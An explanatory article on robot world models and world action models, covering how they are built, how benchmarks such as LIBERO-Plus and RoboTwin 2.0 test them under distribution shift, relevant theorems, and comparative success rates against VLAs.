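# Why action-conditioned world models fail under distribution shift, and how far semantic and physical priors help

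## What is an action-conditioned world model, and what counts as a distribution shift?

An action-conditioned world model is a learned model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change if the robot takes a particular action. Robotics researchers use these models to plan movements and to train or test other controllers, and many recent models also produce the actions. Most start from a network already trained on large collections of images or internet video, and are then trained on a much smaller set of robot recordings. They work best in conditions like those in the recordings, and their success rates often fall steeply when the lighting or camera position changes. Such a mismatch between training and use is called a distribution shift.

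The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators and models that generate video and actions together. Here it means any learned model that predicts how an environment will change.

The running example is a robot arm with a two-finger gripper at a table, filmed by a fixed camera. The arm has to reach for a mug, grasp it and set it on a saucer. The model was trained on recordings of people steering the arm through this task about fifty times, all in one room under one lamp.

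### Forward, inverse and joint models

Here, *o* is the current observation (the camera image, usually with the robot's own joint readings), *a* is the action, *o′* is the next observation and *g* is the task, such as the instruction "put the mug on the saucer". The expression p(x | y) is the probability of x given y.

A **forward model** gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the current observation and an action:

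p(o′ | o, a)

If the gripper is ten centimetres to the left of the mug and the command is "move five centimetres right", a good forward model returns an image in which the gap is five centimetres. Zhu's definition conditions on the whole history of observations and actions rather than the latest image alone, because one image does not show how heavy the mug is or whether it is already sliding. The model has to infer such hidden properties from earlier observations and actions.

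Without the action, the model is an ordinary video predictor, p(o′ | o). It can learn from internet video, which doesn't include motor commands. But it averages over whatever the people in the videos did, so it cannot compare the effects of different actions.

An **inverse dynamics model** (IDM) runs the other way. It takes two successive observations and gives the action that links them:

p(a | o, o′)

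Given an image of the ten-centimetre gap and then one of the five-centimetre gap, the inverse dynamics model should output "five centimetres right". Other pairs of images may have no correct answer or several because, as Zhu points out, a predicted transition can be physically infeasible, and different actions can lead to much the same picture.

A **joint model** covers future observations and actions together, given the current observation and the task: p(o′, a | o, g). The chain rule of probability splits it in two ways:

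p(o′, a | o, g) = p(a | o, g) × p(o′ | o, a, g)

p(o′, a | o, g) = p(o′ | o, g) × p(a | o, o′, g)

In the upper line, a policy picks an action and a forward model predicts the consequence. In the lower line, a video predictor proposes a future and an inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers the action that would produce it. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) builds a framework around this pair of equations, using the same architecture to generate video first, actions first, or both at once. The two lines are mathematically equal, but the trained networks may disagree because each factor has its own errors.

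Dividing a joint model's probability by the policy's probability gives a forward model, p(o′ | o, a, g). According to a proposition in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026), this works only for actions to which the training behaviour gave positive probability. If every demonstrator approached the mug from the handle side, even a perfect joint model does not determine what happens when the gripper approaches from the other side.

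### Latents, denoising and action chunks

Most of these models use an encoder to turn each image into a numerical code, called a latent, and then predict in that code rather than in raw pixels. The two families of latents that matter here keep different information from the image.

A reconstruction code comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learn to compress a picture into fewer numbers (the encoder) and rebuild it (the decoder). *Cosmos Policy* (2026), a robot policy from NVIDIA and Stanford, uses a VAE that compresses each block of 8×8 pixels across four frames from 768 numbers to 16. The first frame is compressed only in space. The decoder has to redraw the whole scene from the code, so the code has to keep the grain of the table and the lamp's reflection on the glaze as well as the mug.

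A semantic code comes from a network that isn't trained to reconstruct pixels. Sources include DINOv2, which learned from still images, and the video encoder in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which learned to predict the features of masked video patches instead of their pixels. Assran, Bardes and colleagues argue that predicting pixels forces a network to model unpredictable detail, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, while predicting features lets it focus on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object. In the mug scene, a semantic code should record where the mug is and which way its handle points, but it tends to lose the exact glint on the rim.

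Which details an encoder loses depends on what its training rewarded. The loss doesn't come from shrinking the image, since V-JEPA 2's encoder turns a 256 by 256 image into a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers per cell, which is more numbers than the image had. Some information about appearance also remains. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate decoder that turns DINOv2 features back into pictures so that people could inspect the predictions.

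Video generators usually produce their latents by **denoising**. During training, the system adds random noise *n* to the clean latents *x* of a recorded clip, and a network D learns to remove it by minimizing the average of ‖D(x + n) − x‖². The latent of the current frame stays clean and guides the denoising of the rest. At run time, the latents of future frames start as pure noise, and the network refines them over several steps into those of a clip that fits the current frame and the instruction. OpenWAM uses flow matching, a closely related method in which the network learns the direction from noise to the clean latent. The same network can also denoise movements, because they too are lists of numbers.

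Robots commonly receive their actions in **action chunks**, short sequences that the model predicts at once and the robot executes before the model takes in a new image. Chunks make the motion smoother, but if the mug slips halfway through one, the model can't correct for it until the chunk ends. Closed-loop control uses new observations to keep correcting the next actions, and chunk length determines how often those corrections can happen.

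### Planner, policy or simulator

The natural comparison is with the vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy p(a | o, g) built on a network that learned mostly from still images paired with text. OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 are well-known examples. Given the camera image and the instruction "put the mug on the saucer", a VLA outputs the next action chunk, usually without predicting what those actions will do.

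DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC, the action-conditioned version of V-JEPA 2, each combine **a forward model with a planner**. Both keep a pretrained encoder fixed and train only a predictor on top of it. DINO-WM attaches the action to the features of every image patch and predicts the next set of features. V-JEPA 2-AC trains its predictor on under 62 hours of robot video, using an encoder that was pretrained on more than a million hours of internet video. Each of its actions is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening.

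The user supplies a picture of the goal, say the gripper closed around the mug. The planner then looks for the action sequence a₁ … a_T that minimizes the distance

‖P(a₁ … a_T; z) − z_goal‖

where z is the latent of the current image, z_goal that of the goal picture, and P the forward model's prediction after T steps. The search in both systems is the cross-entropy method. It draws many random action sequences from a bell curve, runs each through the forward model, keeps the ones that end nearest the goal, re-centres the curve on those and draws again. In V-JEPA 2-AC the robot executes only the first action, takes a new image and plans afresh.

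A VLA has to learn a task from demonstrations. The planner is given its task as an image at run time, so it only needs recordings of how the arm and objects move. But it has to search before every step, and each choice depends on predictions for actions that may not appear in the recordings.

A world action model (WAM) is a policy trained to predict both future observations and actions, usually on a pretrained video generator. Cosmos Policy changes the generator very little, inserting extra frames into its sequence of latents. With one wrist camera and two fixed cameras, the sequence has eleven frames: a blank placeholder, the robot's joint state, three current images, the action chunk, the future joint state, three future images, and a value that estimates how well things will turn out. The action frame is filled with copies of the chunk's numbers. The model denoises the action frame and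 everything after it together, and the robot executes the chunk. The policy can discard the predicted images, or generate several candidate chunks and use the predicted values to choose among them.

Other WAMs arrange video and action prediction differently. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) classes LingBot-VA as an inverse-dynamics design, which predicts the video and then infers the actions from it. The paper describes DreamZero as a hybrid that learns video and actions jointly but relies implicitly on inverse dynamics at run time. Fast-WAM also trains on both but can output actions without generating future frames, which makes it a *latent WAM*. The others are *explicit WAMs*, which generate future frames while the robot works. *UniW(A)M* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines four such arrangements in one network, and two of them generate no video at run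 time.

According to *Do World Action Models Generalize Better Than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), WAMs differ from VLAs in their pretrained backbone, training and prediction target. Both mainly imitate demonstrations. At run time, a latent WAM takes an image and an instruction and outputs actions, just as a VLA does, so any advantage it has must come from the effect of video-prediction training on its weights.

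A world model can serve as a **learned simulator**. The policy proposes an action, the forward model predicts the next observation, and the policy responds to that prediction, repeating until the imagined attempt at the mug is over. A learned reward model or a vision-language model then scores the outcome. Researchers can use the scores to evaluate the policy without a robot, or to improve it by reinforcement learning. The policy may well be a VLA, and Zhu cites several projects that fine-tune VLAs this way. In this role the world model never controls the arm, so its errors affect the real robot only through the policy trained in it.

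### Five kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift occurs when a robot has to work in a different mix of rooms, cameras, objects and tasks from the one in its recordings. Sorting shifts by what changes helps in choosing the right response.

| Kind of shift | What changes | In the mug scene | What the robot should do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Light, colours, textures, image noise, irrelevant objects | A warm lamp turns the white mug yellow, and a kettle stands behind it | Nothing: the same movement still works |
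| Geometry | The camera's position, the arm's starting pose, where things stand | The camera sits 30 degrees further round the table, or the arm starts with its elbow raised | Read the same scene from a new picture, or take a new path to the mug |
| Physics | Mass, friction, stiffness | The mug is full, or its glaze is wet | Grip harder and lift more slowly |
| Action channel | How commands become motion, or which commands the robot receives | Commands take effect a fifth of a second late, or "five centimetres" moves the gripper four | Compensate for the difference |
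| Task | The goal or its wording | "Hang the mug on the hook" | Make a different movement, unless only the wording is new |

A model can handle a change in appearance largely by ignoring it, but ignoring most of the other shifts in the table leads to wrong predictions. A code that discards fine visual detail may therefore help with the yellow lamp but not with the full mug, and it may even hurt if the discarded detail was the waterline.

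A shift in physics or in the action channel may also be invisible in the first image. For example, a full mug looks like an empty one from the side. The shift then shows only in the motion that follows a command or contact, so a model that takes a single image as input cannot detect it.

These kinds of shift can overlap. A higher table, for example, changes both the view and the reach. A shift can also happen without any change in the room. Assran and colleagues limit each action in their planner's search to about 13 centimetres of gripper movement, because larger actions are relatively unlike those in the model's training data. Without this limit, the search could cause an action-channel shift. A policy's small errors similarly cause a shift by moving the gripper to places that no demonstrator visited.

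### How benchmarks test robust control

Control is robust when the robot still completes its task under shifted conditions without further training on them. The usual measures are the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the robot completes the task, and the drop in that rate, in percentage points, from the original conditions. Both are necessary because a policy that goes from 10% to 8% has a small drop but rarely completes the task.

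Much of the evidence comes from simulation. **LIBERO**, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023, is a collection of tasks in which a single robot arm follows written instructions. It has four standard suites: Spatial, which varies the arrangement of objects; Object, which varies the objects; Goal, which varies the goal; and Long, which varies the length of the task. Training and test conditions are closely matched, so a high score shows that a model has learned the tasks, but not whether it is robust.

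**LIBERO-Plus** keeps the LIBERO tasks and disturbs them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, define seven types of perturbation:

- **Camera viewpoint:** the camera moves back to as much as twice its distance, swings around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turns in place by 2 to 10 degrees.
- **Robot starting state:** the arm's initial joint positions shift by 0.1 to 0.5.
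- **Object layout:** distractors from a set of 416 objects appear, or the target object itself moves or turns.
- **Light:** the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- **Background:** new textures cover the walls or the work surface.
- **Sensor noise:** blur and similar distortions degrade the image.
- **Language:** a language model rewrites the instruction, for instance by padding it with chatter or by describing an object instead of naming it.

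Most of these perturbations change appearance or geometry, as the table above defines them. Object layout falls under both, and the language perturbation changes a task's wording but not its goal. The full benchmark has 10,030 tasks, built from 21 finer components and divided into five levels of difficulty. Fei and colleagues set the levels by how often four existing models succeeded, so "level 5" means hard for those models, not a shift of a fixed number of degrees or centimetres.

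**RoboTwin 2.0** (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides 50 two-arm tasks, with demonstrations generated by automatically written programs instead of human operators. A policy trains on 50 clean demonstrations per task and is then tested in 100 trials in each of two settings. *Easy* uses the same clean scene, while *Hard* randomizes clutter, lighting, textures (from a library of 11,000) and table height. The clutter never includes objects that could pass for the target, so it tests whether a policy can ignore irrelevant objects, not whether it can tell two mugs apart. Hard gives a realistic overall measure of performance, but it changes several factors at once, so its results don't show whether lighting or table height caused a failure, as those of LIBERO-Plus can.

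What counts as a distribution shift depends on the training data as much as on the test. The official leaderboard rule for RoboTwin 2.0, given in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, is to train only on clean demonstrations and report results for clean and randomized scenes separately. Xu and colleagues call the harder setting "clean-to-randomized". Other published results use different training data. For example, StarVLA's *RoboTwin Evaluation* reports on a model trained on 50 clean and 500 randomized demonstrations per task. Because that model trained on randomized scenes, its Hard score measures in-distribution performance. Similarly, Fei and colleagues offer a training set of more than 20,000 perturbed trajectories, and the LIBERO-Plus perturbations are no longer a shift for a model trained on it.

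Both benchmarks omit two rows of the table. Chen and colleagues list mass, friction and control latency among the things that earlier researchers randomized, but neither RoboTwin's Hard setting nor LIBERO-Plus varies any of them. A high score on either is therefore not evidence that a system can handle a full mug or a delayed command.

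## Why expect knowledge of objects and physics to make control robust, and who disagrees?

Fifty demonstrations in one room can't cover every light, camera angle and mug that the arm will encounter. To handle the rest, the model needs knowledge from elsewhere, most obviously from the large image and video collections on which its network first trained. Researchers call this knowledge a prior. A **semantic prior** concerns what things are and which differences matter, so the model can recognize a white mug under a yellow lamp as the same mug. A **physical prior** concerns how things move and interact, for example that a mug tips when something pushes its rim. The researchers in this section all rely on some kind of prior, but they disagree about which kind a robot needs and whether it must predict the future to benefit.

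### The case for learning from video first

The clearest statement of the case comes with DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters that NVIDIA built on an open video generator. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, use the split of a joint model into a video predictor and an inverse dynamics model, but leave the task *g* out of the second factor. Slightly simplified, with *o* standing for all the frames so far and *o′* for the next stretch of video, their equation is

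p(o′, a | o, g) = p(o′ | o, g) × p(a | o, o′)

Leaving *g* out assumes that the instruction matters only for specifying the desired future. Under this assumption, a video of the gripper carrying the mug to the saucer makes the wording of the request redundant.

The two factors can then learn from different data. The video predictor needs no motor commands, so it can learn most of what it needs from internet video. According to Ye and colleagues, the network needs robot recordings only to learn what video of this particular robot looks like and which actions go with it. A VLA has to use robot data to learn the whole step from picture and instruction to movement. It can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because web data covers her face and robot data covers moving cans, but it fails to untie a shoelace if nobody demonstrated untying.

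All this depends on the second factor being easier to learn than the first, and there is good reason to think it is. If some demonstrators put the mug on the saucer and others hang it on a hook, the first image alone doesn't determine the movement, but the first two images together nearly do. In *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023), where the network had no access to the task, pretraining on inverse dynamics clearly beat behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's action from the current observation. The paper's tentative explanation is confounding, since the hidden task influences the demonstrator's action.

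*Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of the field on NVIDIA's developer blog, adds two more reasons. Video generators learn to turn descriptions into visible changes, which could reduce the number of demonstrations needed to connect words to movements. Training on varied video may also keep a large network from overfitting a small robot dataset. The review calls all of these reasons "hypotheses, not conclusions", because nobody had yet run controlled comparisons.

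Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) draw the contrast less cautiously in their survey *World Action Models: The Next Frontier in Embodied AI*, writing that VLAs "learn reactive observation-to-action mappings without explicitly modeling how the physical world evolves". According to The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, they expect a model that simulates a movement before making it to generalize better to unfamiliar objects and settings. The word "explicitly" is important because a VLA doesn't output predictions of the future, but its network may still have learned something about what its actions do. Zhang and colleagues note that policies built on large pretrained models may already represent dynamics implicitly.

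### Who disagrees

Yann LeCun agrees that robots need world models but opposes making them predict pixels. He left his post as Meta's AI chief to start AMI Labs (Becher, 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*). In *World Models*, his slides for an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asks, "Why can't AI deal with high-dimensional continuous data?" and lists video among the examples. AMI Labs' approach is to build models that "learn abstract representations of real-world sensor data, ignoring unpredictable details" and predict within those representations. V-JEPA 2 belongs to the same line of work, known as joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The abstract of EB-JEPA, a software library for such models listed by the Montreal institute Mila, gives the purpose as "avoiding the pitfalls of generative modeling".

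A latent world model is appealing when the lighting changes because it doesn't have to render reflections on a glazed object, so errors in rendering them can't affect its predictions. Ye and colleagues reply that latent world models learn their dynamics from scratch, whereas a pretrained video generator has already learned dynamics. That is about half right for V-JEPA 2-AC, because its encoder learned from internet video but the predictor that connects actions to outcomes learned only from a far smaller set of robot recordings.

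The two sides mainly disagree about whether training can distinguish unpredictable detail from detail that the task depends on. The waterline in a mug, for example, takes up only a few pixels, but the robot needs it. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) states a requirement that both sides would have to meet: the predicted state should bridge differences in appearance while preserving the changes that matter for action. The Decoder reports that Wang and colleagues regard V-JEPA 2 as one of the most promising ways to avoid the computation that video generation requires while keeping its physical grounding, so they don't treat the matter as a choice between camps.

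Another position is that explicit prediction is unnecessary if the robot data is varied enough. The standard example is Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Ye and colleagues describe its approach to new environments as collecting human-operated demonstrations in hundreds of places. Zhang and colleagues list its training data as about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots, others from many tabletops and several types of robot, and web data for captioning, answering questions about images and locating objects. They found that π0.5, trained on this data, matches the robustness of WAMs on some tasks.

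A video backbone doesn't always reduce the need for robot data, either. In the same list, Cosmos Policy needs only 185 demonstrations of its target tasks and no general robot training, but LingBot-VA first trains on 16,000 hours of robot recordings.

This disagreement is narrower than it looks. Ye and colleagues also found that varied data works better than the same number of hours of repeated demonstrations. They dispute that a policy trained only to output actions can make good use of that variety, since it has to infer the dynamics indirectly from noisy pairs of observations and actions. Physical Intelligence has since moved towards prediction, and its newer π0.7 receives generated images of the next subgoal. According to NVIDIA, the company reports that these images speed up training and are necessary for some tasks on which the robot would otherwise fall back on habits from its training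 data. The NVIDIA review predicts that hybrids of the two designs will win.

The remaining objection applies to video generators, JEPA models and VLAs. The objection is that a model that has learned which events tend to occur together will fail when conditions change, unless it has also learned which events cause which. Richens and Everitt (2024) support this view with proofs, which the other positions lack. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a causal model of the system under control.

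### What the Richens theorems prove

Richens and Everitt describe the world as a causal Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable given its causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff, called its utility. A shift is a *local intervention*, which changes one variable by a fixed rule regardless of the other variables' values, such as moving every mug ten centimetres to the left or making every mug full. Random mixtures of these interventions also count as shifts. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

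If the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all decision problems of this kind, its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. The error in each of the model's probabilities is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

A small example gives the idea of the proof. A robot has to label mugs as full or empty without looking inside, and it gets one point for each correct label. At first it answers "empty". Now someone fills a random fraction *q* of the mugs, whatever was in them before, and informs the robot. If its best answer switches to "full" at q = 0.2, then the original share *p* of full mugs must satisfy

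0.2 + 0.8 × p = 0.5

so p = 0.375. An outsider has learned how common full mugs are just by finding the point at which the robot changes its answer. Richens and Everitt use many such switching points to recover the arrows of the graph as well as the probabilities.

The theorem's main assumptions are that the agent knows which shift has occurred, that at least some shifts change the best decision, and that the decision doesn't alter the variables on which the utility depends. The last assumption excludes a robot arm, because its actions are meant to change those variables. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending it in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

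Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their effects never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent may fail sometimes, but for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. Its policy then determines a forward model P̂ whose error satisfies

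|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Take a grasp that works half the time. An agent that is optimal for goals of up to 51 subgoals fixes that probability to within 0.1. If it reaches only half the best achievable success rate, the bound loosens to about 0.14.

The proof again gives the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways, and its choice reveals which it is more likely to achieve. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. The model's average error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals, at roughly the rate in the formula. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends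 the theorem to partially observed environments and less general agents.

An agent does not have to learn every transition accurately. One that is optimal only for goals one step away needs no model of transitions at all. The relative error in estimated probabilities can be very large for rare events, so even an agent that copes well with long tasks may misjudge how often a wet mug slips.

Both theorems show that a robot that copes with everything must contain a world model, but not that containing one enables a robot to cope with anything. Richens and colleagues write that they prove a model exists in the policy, "not its specific use", and that an agent with a model can still fail through errors in planning. The theorems also don't favour WAMs over VLAs, because a VLA that met the conditions would contain a world model too, without ever generating a frame. Richens and colleagues still see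 their result as a reason to build explicit world models, arguing that a general agent has to learn one anyway.

Conversely, Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies for shifted conditions, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's error. But the model has to include every common cause of its variables and be nearly right about every probability. The agent also has to know what the shift is, but a robot that picks up a full mug, for instance, is not told that the mug is full. Training a video generator does not guarantee any of these conditions.

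Even a perfect forward model might not be enough for robust control. Richens and colleagues show that when two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities generally don't determine which one influences the other. The agent can plan for any goal without knowing this while the environment stays the same, but it can matter once something intervenes on one of the variables. The researchers conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Most of the shifts that cause problems for robots are changes of environment.

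### The four links of robust control

Having a world model guarantees little by itself. For its knowledge to help a robot put the mug on the saucer, four things have to go right: the robot must read the state correctly, predict the effect of its action correctly, extract the right action, and keep its errors bounded over time. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), another survey, similarly calls for predictions that are grounded in the robot's actions, stay consistent in space and time, expose their uncertainty, and support closed-loop improvement.

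| Link | How it can break in the mug scene | What a semantic prior could add | What a physical prior could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the state | Under a yellow lamp, the mug no longer registers as a mug | Most of the help: the mug keeps its identity when its colour changes | Clues from motion, such as a mug that starts to slide |
| Predicting the effect | The model predicts a clean lift, but the tea spills | The expectation that mugs may hold liquid | Most of the help, if similar events appear in the video data |
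| Extracting the action | The predicted future is right, but the arm moves four centimetres instead of five | Nothing direct | A clear target, but no motor commands |
| Keeping errors bounded | The gripper drifts a little with every chunk and finally misses the handle | Recognition of the scene from an unfamiliar position | A plausible way to recover, once a new image shows the error |

A WAM with an inverse dynamics model performs the second and third steps in turn. A planner finds the action by searching through predictions, and a VLA merges the two steps into one.

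A test in the NVIDIA review shows how far a physical prior alone helps. The author gave Google's Veo 3.1, a general video generator with no robot-specific fine-tuning, one image of a robot arm at a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. On the single attempt, the motion was smooth, the background stayed stable, and the two actions came in the right order. But the lever never went fully down, and at some points the arm seemed to be pulling it up. The two-finger gripper also turned into a hand with four fingers. The video got the general task right but not the details specific to this robot, and an inverse dynamics model can't find the correct command for a hand the robot doesn't have.

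Robot recordings have to supply those details, and the model's design affects whether they can. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes that in a cascaded WAM, which generates the video first and passes it to a separate inverse dynamics module, errors in the video reach the actions uncorrected. The generator also never learns from bad actions. Joint models such as DreamZero train video and actions together partly for this reason. Almost all WAMs predict only images, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of touch and force sensing among the open problems. In the case of a full mug, this lack weakens the first two links, whatever prior the model has.

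For the last link, DreamZero relies on the control loop. After the robot executes an action chunk, real camera images replace the predicted frames in the model's memory. Ye and colleagues say that this eliminates the compounding errors of long video generation. It stops the model from building new predictions on old ones, but it can't undo a physical mistake. If the last chunk knocked the mug over, the next prediction starts from a fallen mug that may look unlike anything in the recordings.

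### When a richer model only moves the failure

A richer world model can strengthen one link and leave the robot no better at its task. To detect this, researchers would compare two systems trained on the same robot data, under the same kind of shift, and assign each failed attempt to the first link that broke. If F₁ to F₄ are the shares of attempts that fail at each link, the success rate is

S = 1 − (F₁ + F₂ + F₃ + F₄)

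The richer model *removes* failures to the extent that S rises, and *relocates* them to the extent that one share falls and others grow in its place.

Suppose that the simpler model fails in 30 of 100 attempts because it predicts the wrong effect, and in 10 more because it extracts the wrong action. A richer model cuts the prediction failures to 10, but the failures from extracting the wrong action rise to 30. Both models succeed in 60 attempts, so a study that measured only prediction quality would find a large improvement even though the success rate had not changed.

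Some increase in action-extraction failures is harmless, because fewer prediction failures let more attempts reach that stage, here 90 instead of 70. At the old failure rate of one in seven, about 13 of those 90 would fail, and the success rate would rise to about 77%. That 30 fail instead of 13 shows that the richer model has made action extraction worse, perhaps because its videos show motions that were not in the inverse dynamics model's training data.

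A system can also fail less under one kind of shift and more under another. Its success rate might rise ten points under new lighting and fall ten when the camera moves, which an average over all conditions would hide. A VLA has no separate prediction to inspect, so a comparison with one can't assign its failures to the second or third link and has to rely on the success rates under each shift.

Ye and colleagues report that most of DreamZero's failures come from the generated video, and that the policy "faithfully executes whatever trajectory the video predicts". They see this as encouraging, because a better video generator should then make a better robot. DreamZero also got further than the VLAs in their tests, so it avoided at least some failures. But such a policy also follows the video when it is wrong. According to The Decoder, Wang and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong prediction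 can set off a long chain of actions that is hard to stop.

The VLAs in the same tests often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction, apparently because grasping dominated their training data. A WAM would make the same mistake one step earlier if its video generator responded to a new kind of instruction by generating another familiar grasp.

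## How much success is lost when conditions change, and do models that predict the future lose less?

If predicting the future protects a robot from changed conditions, the benefit should be clearest in planners, because they choose every action by searching through a forward model's predictions. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) ran three planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which a small agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat canvas until the scene matches a goal picture. DINO-WM uses a fixed DINOv2 encoder, while LeWM and PLDM are JEPA models that learn their encoder and predictor together. All three were trained on the same expert demonstrations of the task.

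In familiar conditions, LeWM reached the goal in 94% of trials, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM in 78%. A policy that copied the expert's actions without using a forward model succeeded in 75%. On a second task, involving a cube, the same kind of policy scored 84%, compared with 86% for DINO-WM, 72% for LeWM and 62% for PLDM. Planning with a world model therefore had no consistent advantage over copying the expert, even before conditions changed.

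Maes and colleagues then altered one property of the Push-T scene at a time. These are some of the resulting success rates, in per cent:

| What changed | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the canvas | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Colour of the block | 22.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Size of the agent | 22.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 |
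| Size of the block | 20.0 | 18.0 | 16.0 |
| Shape of the agent | 26.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |
| Shape of the block | 12.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The top row is far below 94% because it comes from a harder test. In each trial, the planner has 50 steps to get from a start to a goal that are 25 steps apart in the same recording. The 94% comes from recordings of an expert. For the table, Maes and colleagues used recordings of random actions, which can leave the agent and the block in arrangements an expert would rarely produce.

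LeWM lost about 43 points to unfamiliar arrangements and another 45 when the canvas changed colour. DINO-WM lost 72 points to the unfamiliar arrangements alone. It had little success left to lose when the colours changed, so its small further losses are not good evidence that semantic features protect against a change of colour.

Each condition also seems to have had only about 50 trials, since every altered-scene score is a multiple of two percentage points. With 50 trials, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. LeWM's fall to 6.0% is much too large to be due to chance, but many of the differences between the models could be.

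In a finer test of background colours, LeWM kept a high success rate on green backgrounds and those close to the original white, but failed on most strong reds, blues and purples. The target marker in the original scene is also green. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relies on particular contrasts between background and foreground instead of the geometry of the task.

Maes and colleagues also checked whether bad predictions explained the failures. For LeWM and PLDM, they ran 256 trials in each of four settings, from the training recordings to random recordings with every visual property changed. Prediction error rose as the setting became less familiar. Within each setting, though, the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so the error was a poor guide to whether a plan would work. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures more than the size of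 the error does. It may also matter that a planner only has to rank candidate actions correctly, because an error averaged over the whole latent includes much that doesn't affect the ranking.

These experiments show how fragile planners can be, but not whether they are more fragile than policies that don't predict the future, because Maes and colleagues didn't test the copying policy in the altered scenes.

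### World action models against VLAs

Zhang and colleagues compared policies that predict the future with policies that mostly don't. They built RoboTwin 2.0-Plus by applying the seven kinds of perturbation in LIBERO-Plus, one at a time, to RoboTwin's 50 two-arm tasks. Each task had 50 trials in each condition. They also compared models on LIBERO-Plus, which uses a one-armed robot.

LingBot-VA, Cosmos Policy and GE-Act are WAMs, while π0.5 and X-VLA are VLAs. Motus is a hybrid that contains a pretrained video generator but produces its actions through a separate network. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, the success rates in per cent were:

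| Condition | LingBot-VA | Motus | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.1 | 87.0 | 78.4 | 65.6 |
| Camera | 28.9 | 21.6 | 45.6 | 23.2 |
| Starting pose | 36.2 | 85.0 | 27.6 | 65.2 |
| Language | 87.3 | 83.2 | 74.4 | 64.4 |
| Light | 89.0 | 84.6 | 49.6 | 63.1 |
| Background | 91.3 | 84.4 | 71.7 | 58.6 |
| Noise | 80.9 | 43.1 | 64.9 | 49.7 |
| Layout | 87.9 | 82.8 | 56.8 | 34.8 |
| Total | 74.2 | 71.5 | 58.6 | 53.1 |

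On LIBERO-Plus, they were:

| Condition | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy | GE-Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.9 | 98.5 | 94.4 |
| Camera | 75.4 | 75.8 | 60.7 |
| Starting pose | 77.5 | 63.3 | 77.0 |
| Language | 85.6 | 81.7 | 77.4 |
| Light | 96.9 | 96.5 | 95.8 |
| Background | 94.6 | 88.9 | 86.0 |
| Noise | 89.7 | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| Layout | 85.7 | 82.2 | 80.2 |
| Total | 85.7 | 82.2 | 80.3 |

The best-performing model is a WAM on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus but a VLA on LIBERO-Plus. Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs are highly robust and attribute π0.5's good results to its varied training data.

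However, the RoboTwin 2.0-Plus totals are a poor measure of how much each model *lost*, because they average all eight conditions, including the unchanged one. The average over the seven perturbations alone is 71.6% for LingBot-VA, 69.2% for Motus, 55.8% for π0.5 and 51.3% for X-VLA. Compared with their unchanged scores, LingBot-VA lost 20.5 points and π0.5 lost 22.6, so nearly all of LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5 already existed under unchanged conditions. X-VLA, a VLA, lost the least, at 14.3 points, but it also started with the lowest success rate.

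On LIBERO-Plus, the WAMs GE-Act and Cosmos Policy lost 14.1 and 16.3 points of success. Among the VLAs in the comparison, only π0.5 lost less, at 11.2 points. The others lost between 18 points (ABot-M0) and 52 (UniVLA).

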